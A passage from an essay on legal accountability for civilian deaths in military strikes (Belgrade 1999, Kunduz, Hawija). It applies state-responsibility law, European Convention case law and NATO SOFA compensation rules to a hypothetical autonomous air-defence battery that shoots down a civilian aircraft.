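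The second body was the European Court of Human Rights. On 23 April 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade, killing 16 people. Relatives of some of the dead and one survivor brought a case, *Banković*, against the 17 NATO members that were parties to the Convention. In December 2001 the court declared the case inadmissible. It held that bombing people from the air did not bring them within the jurisdiction of the states that bombed them, so it never considered whether the strike was lawful or whose act it was.

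The court might decide *Banković* differently today. In 2025, in a case Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, it accepted that a state's military attacks on foreign territory could bring the victims within that state's jurisdiction.

One person, the broadcaster's director Dragoljub Milanović, went to prison over the attack. In 2002 a Serbian court sentenced him to ten years for failing to evacuate the staff although he knew that NATO might bomb the building.

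### Who lost office, who was charged and who paid

| | Kosovo, 1999 | Kunduz, 2009 | Hawija, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | American agencies (the embassy); the tribunal's committee | ISAF, the UN, an Afghan commission, German military police, prosecutors and the Bundestag | The coalition, Dutch prosecutors and the Sorgdrager commission |
| What became public | American testimony on the embassy; the committee's report | The Bundestag's report; ISAF's reports stayed classified | The Dutch role in 2019; the commission's report in 2025 |
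| Who lost office | No minister; the CIA dismissed one officer | A minister, the top general and a state secretary | Nobody |
| Who was prosecuted | Nobody from NATO at the tribunal; the broadcaster's director in Serbia | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who paid | The United States, for the embassy | Germany, $5,000 per victim | The Netherlands, for projects in the town |

These cases probably make accountability look better than it usually is, because they became scandals. Most of the table would be blank for strikes that no journalist or parliament examined.

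These cases also complicate the prediction that inquiries will blame whoever acted last. Klein, the American pilots at Kunduz and the Dutch pilot at Hawija faced no known penalty. The officials who lost their posts in Germany did so mainly because they had failed to pass on or disclose information. This gives ministers a stronger reason to tell parliament the truth after a strike than to prevent the strike.

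In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024) argues that the existing rules on command and state responsibility are sufficient for military AI. She says armed forces should concentrate on giving commanders predictable systems, proper training and discipline. She may be right that the law needs no new category of responsibility. But at Kunduz, investigators knew who had given the order and why, and the existing rules still produced no conviction, disciplinary penalty or court-ordered compensation. A lack of punishment after an autonomous weapon kills civilians would therefore not prove that the machine caused a responsibility gap.

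### Whom the public blames

The political scientist James Igoe Walsh tested whether leaders can escape blame by pointing to an autonomous weapon, as some critics fear. In a survey experiment published in 2015 as *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, he asked participants whom they held responsible when a military operation went wrong, and compared autonomous weapons with others. Participants still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, but they also blamed the people who had designed and programmed it.

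The result suggests that the public would not accept "the software did it" as an excuse. But survey participants know what happened because the researcher tells them. For more than four years, the Dutch public could not blame its government for Hawija because people did not know that a Dutch aircraft had dropped the bombs. The participants' answers also had no consequences for them, whereas voters have to weigh a mistaken strike against everything else a government has done.

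Public blame may also fall on an operator who could have done little to prevent the harm. One possible reason is what Douer and Meyer call a double bind, in which someone has a duty but not the authority to carry it out. The operator in the border example would face this if state A told the crew to supervise the battery but only the allied commander could take it out of autonomous mode.

### Whose act was the border shooting?

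In the border example, state A's battery shot down a civilian aircraft over state C while under an allied commander from state B. Article 7 is hard to apply because no person controlled the particular shot, so a judge would have to look at the human decisions closest to it. The commander chose autonomous mode while acting as a NATO officer, which is a reason to attribute the shooting to NATO. State A's crew had the stop button, and state A kept the power to discipline them, which are reasons to attribute it to state A.

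Under the Dutch approach, both could be responsible. The appeal court in Nuhanović's case also treated the ability to prevent an act as a form of control. That would count against state A, which could have forbidden autonomous mode when it transferred authority over the battery. State B has a better defence because its officer was carrying out NATO's orders, but it kept the power to discipline that officer. No special rule is needed for state C, because it decided to leave the strip of its own airspace open to civilian flights.

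The ultimate authority test from the Kosovo decision would suit the governments best. The Security Council has not authorised the operation in the example, so a court would have to apply the test to the North Atlantic Council instead. If the court did so, the shooting would be NATO's act alone, and NATO could claim immunity.

The families would still be in a stronger position than those in Belgrade or Kunduz, because the deaths happened on an ally's territory. If state C is a party to the European Convention, it has a duty to protect life there and to investigate the deaths, and it could not use the defence that succeeded in *Banković*. Under the NATO Status of Forces Agreement of 1951, state A would normally have the first right to prosecute its crew for acts on duty. If it declined, state C could prosecute them, which Afghanistan could not do after Kunduz.

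The same agreement contains a scheme for compensation. The families would claim from state C under the rules that apply to its own armed forces, and the allies would then divide the cost. For an award of €10 million, the shares would be:

| Who is responsible | State A pays | State B pays | State C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A only | €7.5 million | Nothing | €2.5 million |
| States A and B | €4 million | €4 million | €2 million |
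| All three | €3.3 million | €3.3 million | €3.3 million |

State A would therefore save money by showing that the commander from state B was also at fault, which could make the allies less willing to share evidence with each other.

The scheme also has an exception for "war damage" during hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies. The allies in the border example have joined state C's defence in an armed conflict, so they could argue that the exception covers the shooting. The families might then lose access to the scheme when allies are most likely to use autonomous batteries. States A, B and C could prevent this by agreeing, before the battery arrives, to apply the same shares to any civilian aircraft it shoots down by mistake.

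Without such an agreement, the families might have to sue state A in its own courts. If those courts followed Germany's, they could reject the claim because the harm occurred in an armed conflict abroad. If they considered the facts, they would probably ask, as the German judges did about Klein, whether anyone could have foreseen that civilians were there. State A would find it harder than Germany did to deny that this was foreseeable, because light aircraft crossed the strip every night. The families would also need the battery's test results to show that state A knew the battery could mistake such aircraft for drones, and state A could try to keep those results secret for years.
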